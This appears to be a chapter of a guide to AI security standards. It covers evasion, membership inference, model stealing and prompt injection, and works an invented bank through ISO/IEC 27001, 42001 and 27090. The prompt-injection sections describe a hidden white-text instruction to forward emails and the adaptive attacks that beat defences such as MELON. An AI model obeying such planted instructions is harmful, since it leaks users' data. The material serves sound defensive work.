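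Evasion worsens decisions based on the model's output, such as which emails to deliver. A single disguised input is hard to detect because the attacker designed it to look normal. The attacker's search for an input that works is easier to notice, because it often involves sending many nearly identical inputs from the same account.

Companies put detectors in front of language models to sort incoming text into harmless and hostile, much as spam filters sort email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on four of these detectors. A program used a language model to suggest variations of a hostile text, picked the best ones based on the detector's confidence in each, and varied those again. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against the fourth.

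Those figures are for attackers who had plenty of computing power and could see the detector's confidence score. A detector that hides its score and limits the number of attempts would probably take longer to get past. However, participants in an online contest also got past all the detectors, with hundreds of successful attacks in total.

The best-known mitigation is adversarial training. The developer creates disguised inputs, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. In the most thorough version, the developer runs the attacker's search at every training step and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst loss found. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The model becomes robust mainly against the kinds of disguise it was trained on.

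An easier option for the spam filter is to keep every word's weight at −0.5 or above. "Meeting" and "minutes" together then lower the spam score only from 5 to 4, and the message goes to junk. But a genuine email from a club treasurer about the prize, the bank transfer and the minutes of the last meeting also goes to junk.

Another mitigation is to blur or otherwise distort a copy of each input and compare the model's answers to both versions. An attacker's carefully calculated changes to an input often stop working after a small distortion, so a large difference between the answers suggests an attack. The drawback is that the model must run at least twice for every input.

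In 2016 researchers proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's softened outputs to make it less sensitive to small changes in the input. Carlini and Wagner showed the same year that it did not withstand attacks.

### Membership inference and model inversion

For membership inference, the attacker needs a record to test and, ideally, the model's confidence in its answers. The attack works because a model usually has a lower loss on its training data than on other data. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if the model's loss on it, L(θ, x, y), is below a threshold τ.

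Suppose a competitor wants to know whether the mail provider trained its filter on emails about a secret project called Halcyon. The competitor sends a message containing only the word "Halcyon" and reads the score, p. The correct label is "wanted", so the loss is −ln(1 − p).

- If the training data included emails about Halcyon, the word might have a weight of −4. The probability of spam is then 0.09%, and the loss is 0.0009.
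- If it did not, the word has a weight of 0. The probability is 4.7%, and the loss is 0.049.

A threshold of 0.01 separates the two cases, but the test gives the wrong answer for a message that says only "meeting minutes". That message scores −3, so its loss is 0.0025, and the competitor would conclude that this exact message was in the training data. The loss is actually low because the filter was trained on thousands of similar messages.

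Stronger attacks correct for this by training reference models, some with the record in question and some without it. The attacker then divides the likelihood of the observed loss with the record by its likelihood without the record. A large ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. This method is much more accurate, but training so many models takes a lot of compute, so for years researchers tried it only on small models or used weaker attacks on large ones.

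In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled LiRA, one of the strongest membership inference attacks, to language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

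This is fairly reassuring for someone whose blog post is one of millions in a training set, but less so for Halcyon, because an average over many records can hide a few unusual ones that the model has memorized. Companies also often train a model further on a small set of their own documents, whereas Hayes and colleagues studied models trained on a huge general collection.

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a training record they don't have. If the model recognizes employees' faces, the attacker can start with a grey image, query the model for its confidence that the image shows a certain employee, and change the pixels to raise that confidence. After enough rounds, the image may resemble the photos of that person in the training data. The attacker is searching for the input x that maximizes p(y | x), the probability the model assigns to a chosen answer y. Evasion uses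 the same kind of search but requires the input to stay close to a real one.

Inversion and membership inference both compromise the confidentiality of training data and, if the data is about people, their privacy. Inversion takes thousands of queries when the attacker doesn't know the weights, so the provider may notice a long series of similar inputs on which the model's confidence rises. Membership inference can take a single query per record, which looks like ordinary use.

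The most reliable mitigation is to keep sensitive data out of the training set, though the model then can't learn from it. If the data must be included, the developer can choose a smaller model or a simpler type of model, which has less capacity to memorize individual records but may perform worse. Hiding the model's confidence scores also helps.

A language model sometimes reproduces its training text when prompted, so an attacker may not need to calculate anything. OWASP AI Exchange treats this as a separate threat. The operator can compare the model's output with an index of the training data and block long matches, but this misses short or paraphrased passages.

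### Model stealing

Access control protects a model's files, but stealing a model through its answers takes only a customer account and patience.

The spam filter is an easy target if it shows its scores, because the thief can send one word at a time and read off that word's weight. A filter that knows 50,000 words takes 50,000 messages to copy, or 50 days at a limit of 1,000 messages a day. If the filter shows only "inbox" or "junk", the thief learns just one yes-or-no fact about a weight from each message. At ten messages per word, the attack would take 500 days, and the filter would have retrained about 71 times by then, but a thief with 100 accounts would need only five days.

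Attackers usually copy a neural network by sending it a large and varied set of inputs, recording the outputs and training a new network on them. The copy is only approximate, but it is often good enough for finding inputs that evade the original, because according to OWASP AI Exchange, inputs that fool a simpler model tend to fool the original as well. Model inversion and membership inference need a much more exact copy.

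The owner of a copied model loses the commercial advantage it gave. The owner's rate limits and monitoring don't apply to the copy, which may also lack the original's safeguards. OWASP cites Anthropic's February 2026 claim that competitors could use such copying to create models that will produce harmful content.

A sign of model stealing is heavy use that covers an unusually wide range of inputs. A customer who tests the product thoroughly before buying it produces much the same pattern, so somebody has to investigate each case. OWASP concedes that a model is typically hard to protect if customers are allowed to use it intensively.

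Developers can watermark a model to try to prove theft later. They train it to give peculiar answers to a few secret inputs, and if a suspected copy gives the same answers, it probably comes from their model. This works well if the thief copied the model's files, but less well if the thief trained a new model on the original's answers, because the thief probably never sent the secret inputs and so had no peculiar answers to train on.

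### Prompt injection

A direct prompt injection takes only access to the model as a user, and an indirect one only some text where the model will read it, such as in an email, a web page or an image. An indirect attack on the mail provider's AI assistant could go like this:

1. A stranger sends the user an invoice. In white letters on a white background, it also contains an instruction to forward the ten latest emails to the stranger's address.
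2. The user asks the assistant to summarize the day's mail.
3. The software puts the user's request and the text of all the emails into one prompt.
4. The language model takes the stranger's sentence for part of its task and calls the tool that forwards emails.

Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into fields meant for names or addresses. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can mark the emails as untrusted and tell the model to ignore any instructions in them, but the model may still follow them.

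The damage from the attack depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead the user, while one that sends emails can leak the contents of the inbox. The attack is easiest to detect by watching the assistant's actions, such as forwarding ten emails when the user asked for a summary.

Defences often seem more effective than they are because their developers test them with a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, including the four detectors. Most were defences against prompt injection, and the rest were against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own safety rules. For each defence, the researchers chose an attack they expected to work and adapted it to that defence, usually with a program that wrote injections, scored the results and improved the best ones.

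Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could fulfil the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help against that injection, because the injected text doesn't contradict the request.

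Training the model to resist known attacks worked no better. One such defence, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of attacks in its developers' tests, but 96% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Another defence, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action again, the instruction must have come from the untrusted text. Adaptive attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time even when the attackers didn't know how it worked. Attackers who did know raised this to 95% by adding that their instructions did not apply if the assistant was only writing a summary.

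More than 500 people also took part in the contest. On the tasks used to compare them with the search program, they collectively broke every defence, while the program succeeded 69% of the time.

The experiment is more than a year old, and it assumed attackers with large resources. It also tested most of the defences one at a time, while a careful company would combine several. Still, it is strong evidence that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is a poor predictor of how well a defence will hold up. A buyer who sees "blocks 99% of prompt injections" should ask whether the testers were allowed to adapt their attacks. Filters are still worth having, because they stop careless attackers at little cost.

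OWASP AI Exchange has drawn the same conclusion and advises organizations to assume that some injections will succeed. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these abilities in any one session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data, and changing things or sending information out. The mail assistant already has the first two, because it reads strangers' emails and has access to the inbox, so a person would have to approve every message it sends. This takes up the user's time, and people who have approved many harmless messages may approve the next one without reading it.

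A more selective approach is to give each part of the system only the rights it needs for its current task. The part that summarizes emails then has no access to the mail server, so an attacker who takes control of it can corrupt a summary but can't forward emails. This takes more design work and is difficult when nobody knows in advance what the agent will have to do.

### Output injection

Output injection works only if the attacker has some influence over what the model writes, often through prompt injection, and another system treats that output as trustworthy.

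For example, a stranger could use an email to tell the assistant to include program code in its summary. If the provider's website inserts the summary into the page without checking it, the user's browser runs the code as though the provider had written it. The code might then read other emails on the page.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives similar examples for other systems. A model may write a database query that deletes records, or a file path outside the folder the program is supposed to use. The experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how serious this can get, because the agent's software ran whatever the model wrote as a command. The hostile output came from poisoned training data, so a filter on incoming emails would not have prevented it.

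Insecure output handling damages the system that receives the output, which may contain no AI, so OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* lists it alongside ordinary attacks on software. It also produces similar signs to those attacks, such as unexpected code on a web page or database commands that the application does not normally send.

Conventional defences work well here. OWASP advises programmers to treat the model like any other user and check everything it writes before passing it on. The provider's website can encode the summary so that the browser displays any code as text instead of running it. This takes little effort, although the assistant may lose some formatting, such as clickable links. The defence is weaker for an agent whose job is to write and run commands, because those commands have to run. The operator can only restrict which commands are allowed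 and what they can reach.

### How the mitigations affect one another

Hiding the model's confidence hinders several attacks. It slows the search for a disguise that gets past the model, keeps someone stealing the model from learning its exact weights, and removes the number that membership inference and inversion rely on. If the spam filter shows only "inbox" or "junk", a message containing just "Halcyon" goes to the inbox whether the word has a weight of −4 or 0, so an attacker can't tell which.

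The protection is incomplete, however, because the competitor can still send "Halcyon" together with "prize" and "transfer". The message scores 1 and reaches the inbox if the filter was trained on emails about the project; otherwise it scores 5 and goes to junk. Hiding the confidence also makes the model less useful to honest users, especially in fields such as medicine, where a doctor needs to know how sure the model is. Rounding the confidence instead of hiding it is a compromise.

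Limits on the number of queries also work against several attacks, but not equally well. OWASP AI Exchange gives rough figures for how many queries an attacker needs:

| Attack | Queries to the target | Effect of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion or inversion without knowledge of the model | Thousands | Strong |
| Evasion or inversion with full knowledge of the model | About a tenth as many | Moderate |
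| Evasion with a disguise found on another model | None while searching | None |
| Model stealing | More, the more varied the inputs | Strong, unless the thief has many accounts |
| Membership inference | One or more per record | Weak for a single record |
| Prompt injection | Often dozens to hundreds, but sometimes one | Weak against ready-made attacks |

Limiting a user to one query per minute stretches a 10,000-query attack to about a week, which gives the provider time to notice it. The limit also makes it more important to prevent model theft, because a thief with a copy of the model can search for disguised inputs as fast as they like.

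Adversarial training can make privacy worse. It trains the model to keep its loss low on each training record and on every slightly altered version of it. A large neural network can do this by memorizing the record and its surroundings. Its loss on training records then falls further below its loss on other records, and membership inference measures this gap. OWASP notes two related points separately: adversarial training can lead to overfitting (learning individual training records too closely), and overfitting makes membership inference and inversion easier.

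This conflict can be avoided, though. The rule that no word in the spam filter may have a weight below −0.5 protects against both evasion and membership inference. The weight of "Halcyon" can then go no lower than −0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.03. That is close to the 0.049 for an unknown word, and the competitor's threshold of 0.01 no longer separates the two. A developer who adds adversarial training should therefore test for membership inference before and after, instead of assuming that the model has become safer overall.

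A smaller model may help against two attacks because it memorizes less of its training data and, in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, was harder to backdoor. But few companies would choose a much less capable agent for that reason alone.

Federated learning leaves no central store of data for an intruder to steal, but a dishonest participant can poison the shared model. According to OWASP AI Exchange, a dishonest coordinator may also be able to reconstruct some of the data from the updates that participants send. Adding noise to the updates makes this harder but also makes the model less accurate.

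An error message can weaken a defence. OWASP recommends telling users when a filter has blocked their input, because honest users need to know what went wrong. But Nasr and colleagues' search program used this kind of feedback to improve its attacks. The mail provider could tell its own customers when it blocks something they typed, without telling strangers anything about the emails they send in.

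## Applying the standard within certified management systems: a worked example

To choose among these mitigations, an organization has to know which attacks could hurt it and how badly. Lindmoor Bank, an invented company with invented figures, shows how it can use the three standards together to find out. The bank holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, is adding ISO/IEC 42001, and runs two AI systems:

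- A fraud classifier checks card payments. When it is unsure about a payment, the bank texts the customer to ask whether it was genuine. Every week the classifier retrains on 240,000 payments that customers have labelled this way.
- An assistant reads the documents that people send in with loan applications and summarizes them for employees. It uses a language model that a supplier hosts.

The standards contribute differently at each step. The entries for ISO/IEC 27090 follow its official scope and the outline on ISO27001security.

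| Step | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the AI assets | Required, unless the bank justifies leaving out the control | Same | Guidance: a map of attacks and assets |
| Choose the attacks | Required to identify risks, but no attacks named | Same | Guidance on at least a dozen attacks |
| Score the risks | Required, with no fixed scale | Same | Guidance on consequences, nothing on scores |
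| Select mitigations | Required to treat risks, but nothing specific to AI attacks | Same | Guidance for each attack |
| Record them | Required | Required | Nothing |
| Assess the impact on people | Nothing | Required | Very little |
| Test and monitor | Required, but the bank chooses the tests | Same | Guidance on detection |
| Review | Required | Required | Nothing |

### Listing the assets

The "bare minimum start" in OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* is an inventory of the AI an organization uses or plans to use. Lindmoor already keeps a software register for ISO/IEC 27001. *Connect security, privacy, AI governance to reduce information risk* (Boyes, 2026) recommends simply adding approved AI tools to such a register.

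Lindmoor records the components of each system separately because different people control them. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* advises organizations to record responsibilities for each component. For the classifier, Lindmoor lists the weights, the retraining program and the customers' answers. For the assistant, it lists the supplier's model, the bank's standing instructions to it, the incoming documents and the assistant's permissions. While making the list, Lindmoor finds that nobody is responsible for the customers' answers. The data scientists and the card fraud department each thought the other checked them. Lindmoor makes the head of card fraud their owner.

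The bank also needs a second scope statement. BSI warns that an ISO/IEC 27001 scope does not automatically extend to the governance of AI. But Lindmoor's existing scope covers card payments and lending, so the information in both AI systems already falls under ISO/IEC 27001. The bank has to assess the security risks to that information now, whether or not it gets the second certificate.

### Choosing the attacks

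For each attack in ISO/IEC 27090, Lindmoor asks whether it could happen to either system and whether it would matter. The questions in the OWASP AI Exchange's free guide to risk analysis help with this.

| Attack | Fraud classifier | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Relevant, because customers supply the labels | Relevant, but mainly up to the supplier |
| Evasion | Relevant, because thieves can change the amount or the shop | Covered under prompt injection |
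| Model stealing | Relevant, because a copy helps thieves practise evasion | Up to the supplier |
| Membership inference and model inversion | Minor, because outsiders see only whether a payment goes through | Up to the supplier for the training data |
| Prompt injection | Impossible, because the classifier does not follow instructions | Relevant |
| Output injection | Impossible, because it produces no text | Relevant, because a website displays the summaries |

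A common error is to treat the guidance as a checklist and adopt every measure for every attack. OWASP AI Exchange reports many cases of protections against threats that effectively don't matter. Lindmoor could spend months protecting the classifier from model inversion while leaving its assistant open to instructions from strangers.

A checklist can also leave out relevant risks. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 largely disregards insiders, so Lindmoor adds the risk that the engineer who retrains the classifier poisons it. The bank treats this risk with an ordinary ISO/IEC 27001 control, segregation of duties, under which a second employee has to release each new version.

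### Scoring the poisoned feedback

Lindmoor multiplies likelihood by consequence, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and accepts scores of 8 or lower.

| Level | Likelihood | Cost of one incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 30 years | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | Once in 10 to 30 years | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 3 | Once in 3 to 10 years | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 4 | Once in 1 to 3 years | €1 million to €10 million |
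| 5 | More than once a year | Over €10 million |

Suppose a gang controls 300 accounts and several newly registered online shops. Every week each account makes four payments of about €450 to these shops and confirms them as genuine. The shops sell nothing, so all 1,200 weekly labels are false. The money returns to the gang, minus card fees, which at 2% come to about €10,800 a week.

The false labels make up only 0.5% of the week's training data (1,200 / 240,000), but they all concern payments of about €450 to new shops. If the data contains only 2,000 labels for such payments, 60% of those are false. The classifier learns to let these payments through, and the gang can then charge stolen cards. With 5,000 cards it would steal €2.25 million, so the consequence is rated 4.

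The likelihood is harder to judge. ISO/IEC 27001 requires organizations to assess the "realistic likelihood" of each risk, using a method that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. OWASP AI Exchange lists kinds of evidence to use, including the attackers' access, motive and budget, their risk of getting caught, how susceptible the system is, and records of past incidents. At Lindmoor, any customer can supply labels, and the possible profit is large. When employees add 1,200 such labels to a copy of the training data, a model retrained on that copy lets through most of the payments it used to stop. But three years of records show no such attack, and the gang would need 300 people willing to lend their identities. The bank rates the likelihood 3, so the risk scores 3 × 4 = 12.

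Organizations often skip this work and have a few people agree on a number in a meeting. Evidence about attacks on AI is scarce, so Lindmoor's 3 could also be wrong. But the bank has written down its reasons, so if it finds a first attempt in its records next year, it will know which assumption to change.

Neither management standard requires an organisation to multiply likelihood by consequence, and the resulting scores can be misleading. A loss of €50 million once in 40 years averages €1.25 million a year, but it scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is acceptable. A loss of €1 million every three years averages only about €0.33 million a year, but it scores 3 × 3 = 9, which is not acceptable. Lindmoor therefore sends every risk with a consequence of 5 to its board, whatever its score.

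### Treating the poisoned feedback

Lindmoor could avoid the risk if it stopped learning from customers' answers, but its investigators can't label 240,000 payments a week, so it chooses two mitigations instead.

The first is a provenance check on the labels. The bank ignores answers from accounts less than six months old and counts only one answer per account each week for any one kind of payment. If 240 of the gang's 300 accounts are new, only 60 false labels remain. Together with the 800 honest ones, they make up 7% of the labels for that kind of payment, down from 60%. (The check would also remove some honest labels, which would raise the share a little.)

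The second is a clean test set of 5,000 payments that investigators have labelled without using customers' answers. It contains 500 frauds, of which the current classifier catches 450, or 90%. Suppose ten of the frauds it catches are payments of about €450 to new shops. If a poisoned version misses all ten and catches everything else as before, its overall rate is still 88%, which could pass for normal variation. Lindmoor therefore counts each type of fraud separately. The bank would see that the new version catches none of these ten frauds, and would not release it.

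Both measures make a successful attack less likely, but neither reduces the loss if one succeeds. The risk falls to 2 × 4 = 8, which is just acceptable. Lindmoor doesn't lower the likelihood to 1, because a patient gang could let its accounts age for six months. This leaves no safety margin, because the score returns to 12 if the likelihood is actually still 3. The head of card fraud, as the risk owner, approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

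### Prompt injection in the assistant

At first, the assistant had permission to open any customer's file, change records and send emails. An attacker could apply for a loan and attach a bank statement containing an instruction in white text for the assistant to email the ten richest customers' files to an outside address.

OWASP AI Exchange uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of text from an attacker, access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. Anyone can apply for a loan, and attempting an attack costs almost nothing, so Lindmoor rates the likelihood at 4. Compensation and fines could run to several million euros, so it also rates the consequence at 4, which gives a score of 16.

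Lindmoor first installs a filter, which stops all 200 injections on a list of known attacks. Success against a fixed list is a poor guide to how the filter will perform against attackers who adapt, so a project manager who set the likelihood to 1 and the score to 4 in order to launch soon would again be scoring without evidence. Lindmoor gives its own testers a week to adapt their attacks, and they succeed on 9 of 40 tasks. The bank lowers the likelihood by one level, which gives a score of 3 × 4 = 12.

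The filter alone is therefore not enough, so Lindmoor makes four changes to limit what a successful injection can do:

- The assistant can open only the file of the applicant whose document it is reading.
- It can no longer change records.
- It can draft emails, but an employee has to send them.
- The employees' website shows summaries as plain text and loads no images from outside. Otherwise, an injection could make the assistant include an image whose web address contains customer data, and the data would leak as soon as the browser loaded the image.

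The bank's software enforces these limits by giving the assistant access to one file at a time. Telling the model to open only the applicant's file would not be enough, because a prompt injection could override that instruction.

An attacker can now at most mislead an employee about one application, for example by hiding missed payments. A bad loan of €50,000 has a consequence of 2, so the score is 3 × 2 = 6. Even if the filter were useless, the score would be 4 × 2 = 8, so the bank can accept the risk without relying on the filter.

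However, the same trick could work on many applications, and 20 such loans would cost €1 million. Lindmoor therefore also has an employee compare the summary with the original document before the bank pays out a loan. The new limits also take up staff time. If the assistant drafts 600 emails a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each, that adds up to five hours of work a day.

### The model supplier

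ISO/IEC 27001 requires Lindmoor to include the supplier in its assessment, even though Lindmoor neither trained the assistant's model nor runs it. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the older edition required organizations to control only "outsourced processes", while the current one adds products and services from outside. A rented model is clearly included. Boyes warns that a company that doesn't check where an AI system is hosted or what data it retains may find out only when a client assesses the company's security, or after a breach.

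OWASP AI Exchange suggests asking suppliers where the model runs, what they log, how long they keep the data and whether they train on customers' inputs. It also notes that suppliers seldom say much about their defences against poisoning. If a supplier won't answer, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier.

StackAware, a real company, faced this choice when preparing for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reports that StackAware was too small to negotiate a separate installation with OpenAI, so it accepted the risk that OpenAI might leak its data to other customers. It reduced another risk by using a version of ChatGPT that isn't trained on users' inputs. Both management standards allow an organization to accept a risk from a supplier if it has assessed the risk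 and somebody has the authority to accept it.

Lindmoor has more bargaining power than StackAware. Its contract requires the supplier to give 30 days' notice before changing the model, because the injection test results apply only to the model the bank tested.

### Recording the choices

Lindmoor keeps one Statement of Applicability for both management standards and includes the risks. Four of its entries look like this:

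| Measure | Risk | Related control | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance check on customers' answers | Poisoned feedback | Data provenance (ISO/IEC 42001) | Yes |
| Clean test set before each release | Poisoned feedback | Security testing (ISO/IEC 27001) | Yes |
| One customer file per task | Prompt injection | Access rights (ISO/IEC 27001) | Yes |
| Notice of model changes | Outdated test results | Supplier agreements (ISO/IEC 27001) | From January |

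The related controls are much more general than the measures. An organization can also add measures that match no control in either annex, and ISO/IEC 27001 is now clearer about this. ANSI notes that the 2013 edition called its Annex A "comprehensive", while the current edition calls it a list of "possible" controls.

Lindmoor does not have to cite ISO/IEC 27090 in the statement, but citing the relevant entry and edition would show an auditor where a measure came from. Customers may also want to see the statement. SAP, for example, offers its ISO/IEC 42001 statement on its website.

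### Linking the measures to the impact assessment

The scores so far count only the bank's own losses. For the impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001, Lindmoor also has to consider harm to other people and to society.

The impact assessment reveals a second way to poison the classifier. A dishonest shopkeeper could recruit people to buy from a rival and report the payments as fraud. The classifier would start blocking the rival's customers. Lindmoor would lose almost nothing, but the rival could go out of business. The provenance check also helps against this attack, which the bank had not thought of when it designed the check.

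The assessment also shows that the check may lead the classifier to block honest payments more often for new customers, who include many young people and recent immigrants. The bank ignores answers from new accounts, so the classifier learns less about how these customers spend. Lindmoor decides to compare the rate of wrongly blocked payments for new and old accounts. If the gap grows, it will have investigators label a sample of payments from new accounts.

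Schellman recommends using the impact assessment to inform the risk assessment, so Lindmoor should have started the impact assessment earlier. Lindmoor now adds the attack on the rival shop to its list of risks and scores it for harm to both the shopkeeper and the bank.

### Tests and monitoring

ISO/IEC 27001 requires the bank to decide what it will measure, how and when, who will take the measurements and who will evaluate the results. ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice on detecting each attack, but the bank has to set its own alarm levels, which depend on its normal traffic.

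| Test | When | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that the provenance check rejects | Weekly | Twice the average of the last 12 weeks |
| Clean test set, by type of fraud | Every retraining | Two more missed frauds of any one type |
| 1,200 false labels in a copy of the training data | Every three months | More than 100 get past the check |
| Prompt injection by testers who adapt | Before any change to the model, its instructions or its permissions | Any access to another customer's file |
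| Attempts by the assistant to open a forbidden file | Constantly | A single attempt |

The last test is useful because the assistant has no legitimate reason to open another customer's file. If it tries, an injection has probably got past the filter, even though the software blocks the access.

Lindmoor also has a plan in case its defences fail. IsecT argues that organizations can't rely entirely on prevention and also need measures for detection and recovery. The bank keeps the last 26 versions of the classifier and the labels used to train each one, so it can restore a version from before an attack and retrain without the false labels.

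### Review

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the bank must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever "significant changes" are proposed or occur. ISO/IEC 42001 has similar requirements. NIST's comparison of that standard with its own AI risk framework matches regular review to the clauses on repeating the risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. Lindmoor has to decide which changes are significant. It excludes the weekly retraining, which the clean test set covers, but includes new data sources, a new model from the supplier and any new permission for the assistant.

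Suppose that after eight months, investigators find 90 accounts, all more than six months old, that confirm payments to the same few shops. Somebody has worked out the rule and waited. The likelihood goes back to 3 and the score to 12, so the head of card fraud can no longer accept the risk. Lindmoor decides to use only investigators' labels for payments to new shops. There are about 2,000 such payments a week, which a small team can manage. Customers' answers no longer affect how the classifier treats these payments, so the likelihood returns to 2.

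By then Lindmoor has its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its marketing department wants to advertise the assistant as "27090 certified". This would be false, because no such certificate exists. "Compliant with ISO/IEC 27090" would also mislead, since a reader would assume that somebody had checked. The bank can truthfully say that it holds ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, state the scope of each, and say that it used ISO/IEC 27090 to choose measures against attacks on its AI systems.

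An auditor may still check some of the measures that Lindmoor took from the guidance. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the bank to carry out its own treatment plan and to audit itself against its own requirements as well as the standard's. The bank could have rejected the provenance check at the start, but the check is now in the plan and the Statement of Applicability, so an auditor who finds that employees have switched it off can report a nonconformity.

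## 2023 to 2026: companion projects on privacy, product evaluation and European law

ISO/IEC 27090 can help a bank like Lindmoor choose its defences, but no laboratory can certify a product against it, and a manufacturer can't use it to show that a product complies with the law. It also deals with attacks, whereas an AI system can harm people's privacy without being attacked. SC 27 is working on AI privacy and on the evaluation of AI products. CEN and CENELEC have drafted security requirements for high-risk AI systems, which face some of the strictest rules in the EU's AI Act.

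### Privacy guidance in ISO/IEC 27091

SC 27's working group 5 started work on ISO/IEC 27091 in 2023. It will contain only guidance, so organizations will not be able to get certified against it either. According to the abstract of the ISO/IEC (2025) draft, it is for the same organizations as ISO/IEC 27090, those that develop or use AI systems. It is meant to help them identify privacy risks throughout a system's life, evaluate the consequences and treat the risks.

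ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* outlines the draft as it stood in December 2025:

- Clause 5 explains how to analyse privacy risks, in the same steps as ordinary risk management. Annex A adds detail, and Annex B is a template for describing a use of AI.
- Clause 6 covers threats to the privacy of AI models, including membership inference, model inversion, extraction of training data, poisoning and insiders. The advice is generic, such as limiting access to the model, anonymizing the data, and filtering inputs and outputs.
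- Clause 7 is about building privacy into an AI system throughout its life.

Clause 6 overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 27090, but a privacy assessment weighs the same attack differently. Suppose the mail provider trained its filter on a fertility clinic's emails, and an attacker uses the filter's scores to find out that a certain woman's name was in them. Exposing one name from millions of messages is a small loss for the provider, but it could be a serious one for the patient.

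The draft also covers privacy problems that involve no attack. An AI system can link information about a person from different sources, or infer sensitive details that nobody disclosed. For example, a filter that adapts to each customer may learn that one of them always wants messages from a cancer charity. If the provider's advertising department uses that information, the customer loses privacy even though the system is secure.

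Hinson says that ISO/IEC 27090 largely disregards insiders, but he lists insider risk among the threats in ISO/IEC 27091, the privacy standard. An organization worried that an engineer training its model might leak personal data may therefore find more help in ISO/IEC 27091. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, the privacy draft also discusses using AI as a defence, for instance to detect privacy violations or keep track of people's consent.

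An organization that uses both standards has to check that the measures don't conflict. The mail provider might replace the account names in its training messages with codes so that an intruder who copies the messages can't easily tell whose they are. But the provider needs each account's age to recognize fake accounts, so it should store the age next to the code or keep a separate, well-protected list of which code belongs to which account.

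Hinson's most practical criticism on ISO27001security is that the draft does not deal adequately with people who withdraw their consent after a company has trained a model on their data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, they may insist that the company delete the data. The mail provider can remove a customer's messages and retrain the filter from scratch a few days later. A company with a large neural network can't do this so easily, because it can't tell which weights reflect one person's data, and retraining the network may cost millions. If Hinson is right, the omission is serious, since companies will face such requests whether or not anybody attacks them.

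His other objections are less convincing as criticism of this standard. He wants it to address society's declining control over personal information and the differences between the legal traditions of the United States and those of most other countries. A committee that writes guidance for organizations can't settle either issue.

The national bodies had until the end of February 2026 to vote on the draft of ISO/IEC 27091. Hinson considered the text essentially complete and expected publication in 2026. ANSI's shop lists the 2025 draft as the most recent version. If the national bodies approved the draft but asked for technical changes, publication could easily be delayed until 2027. ISO/IEC 27090 was published 15 months after its vote at the same stage ended, and at that pace ISO/IEC 27091 would come out around the end of May 2027.

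### How evaluators score an attack

Buyers can learn how hard a particular product is to attack from a Common Criteria evaluation, at least for conventional products, but not from either guidance standard. The manufacturer picks its security requirements from ISO/IEC 15408, and the laboratory's evaluators follow ISO/IEC 18045 as they test the product and look for ways to break in.

Almost any product fails against an attacker with unlimited time and money, so evaluators estimate the effort each attack takes, which is called its attack potential. Under the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 18045, they score five factors and add up the points.

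In this invented example, a door lock uses a neural network to recognize employees' faces. An attacker looks for a pattern that, when printed on a pair of glasses, makes the lock mistake him for an employee. The table gives scores for the attack as he first carries it out and after he publishes a program that lets anyone print such glasses.

| Factor | Points | First attack | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
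| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months | Six weeks: 7 | One evening: 0 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
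| Opportunity | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialized, 7 if custom-made, 9 if several kinds are custom-made | Laptop and printer: 0 | Laptop and printer: 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 1 |

Time includes finding the weakness and preparing the attack, as well as the few seconds at the door. The first attacker gets 3 points for knowledge because he used a manual that the manufacturer gives only to business partners who promise to keep it secret. Opportunity means access to the product. The first attacker had to buy a lock and test glasses on it for three weeks, whereas somebody with the finished program needs only a few minutes at the door.

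The total falls into one of five bands:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Attackers the product withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None of the levels |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | Up to basic |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Up to enhanced-basic |
| 20 to 24 | High | Up to moderate |
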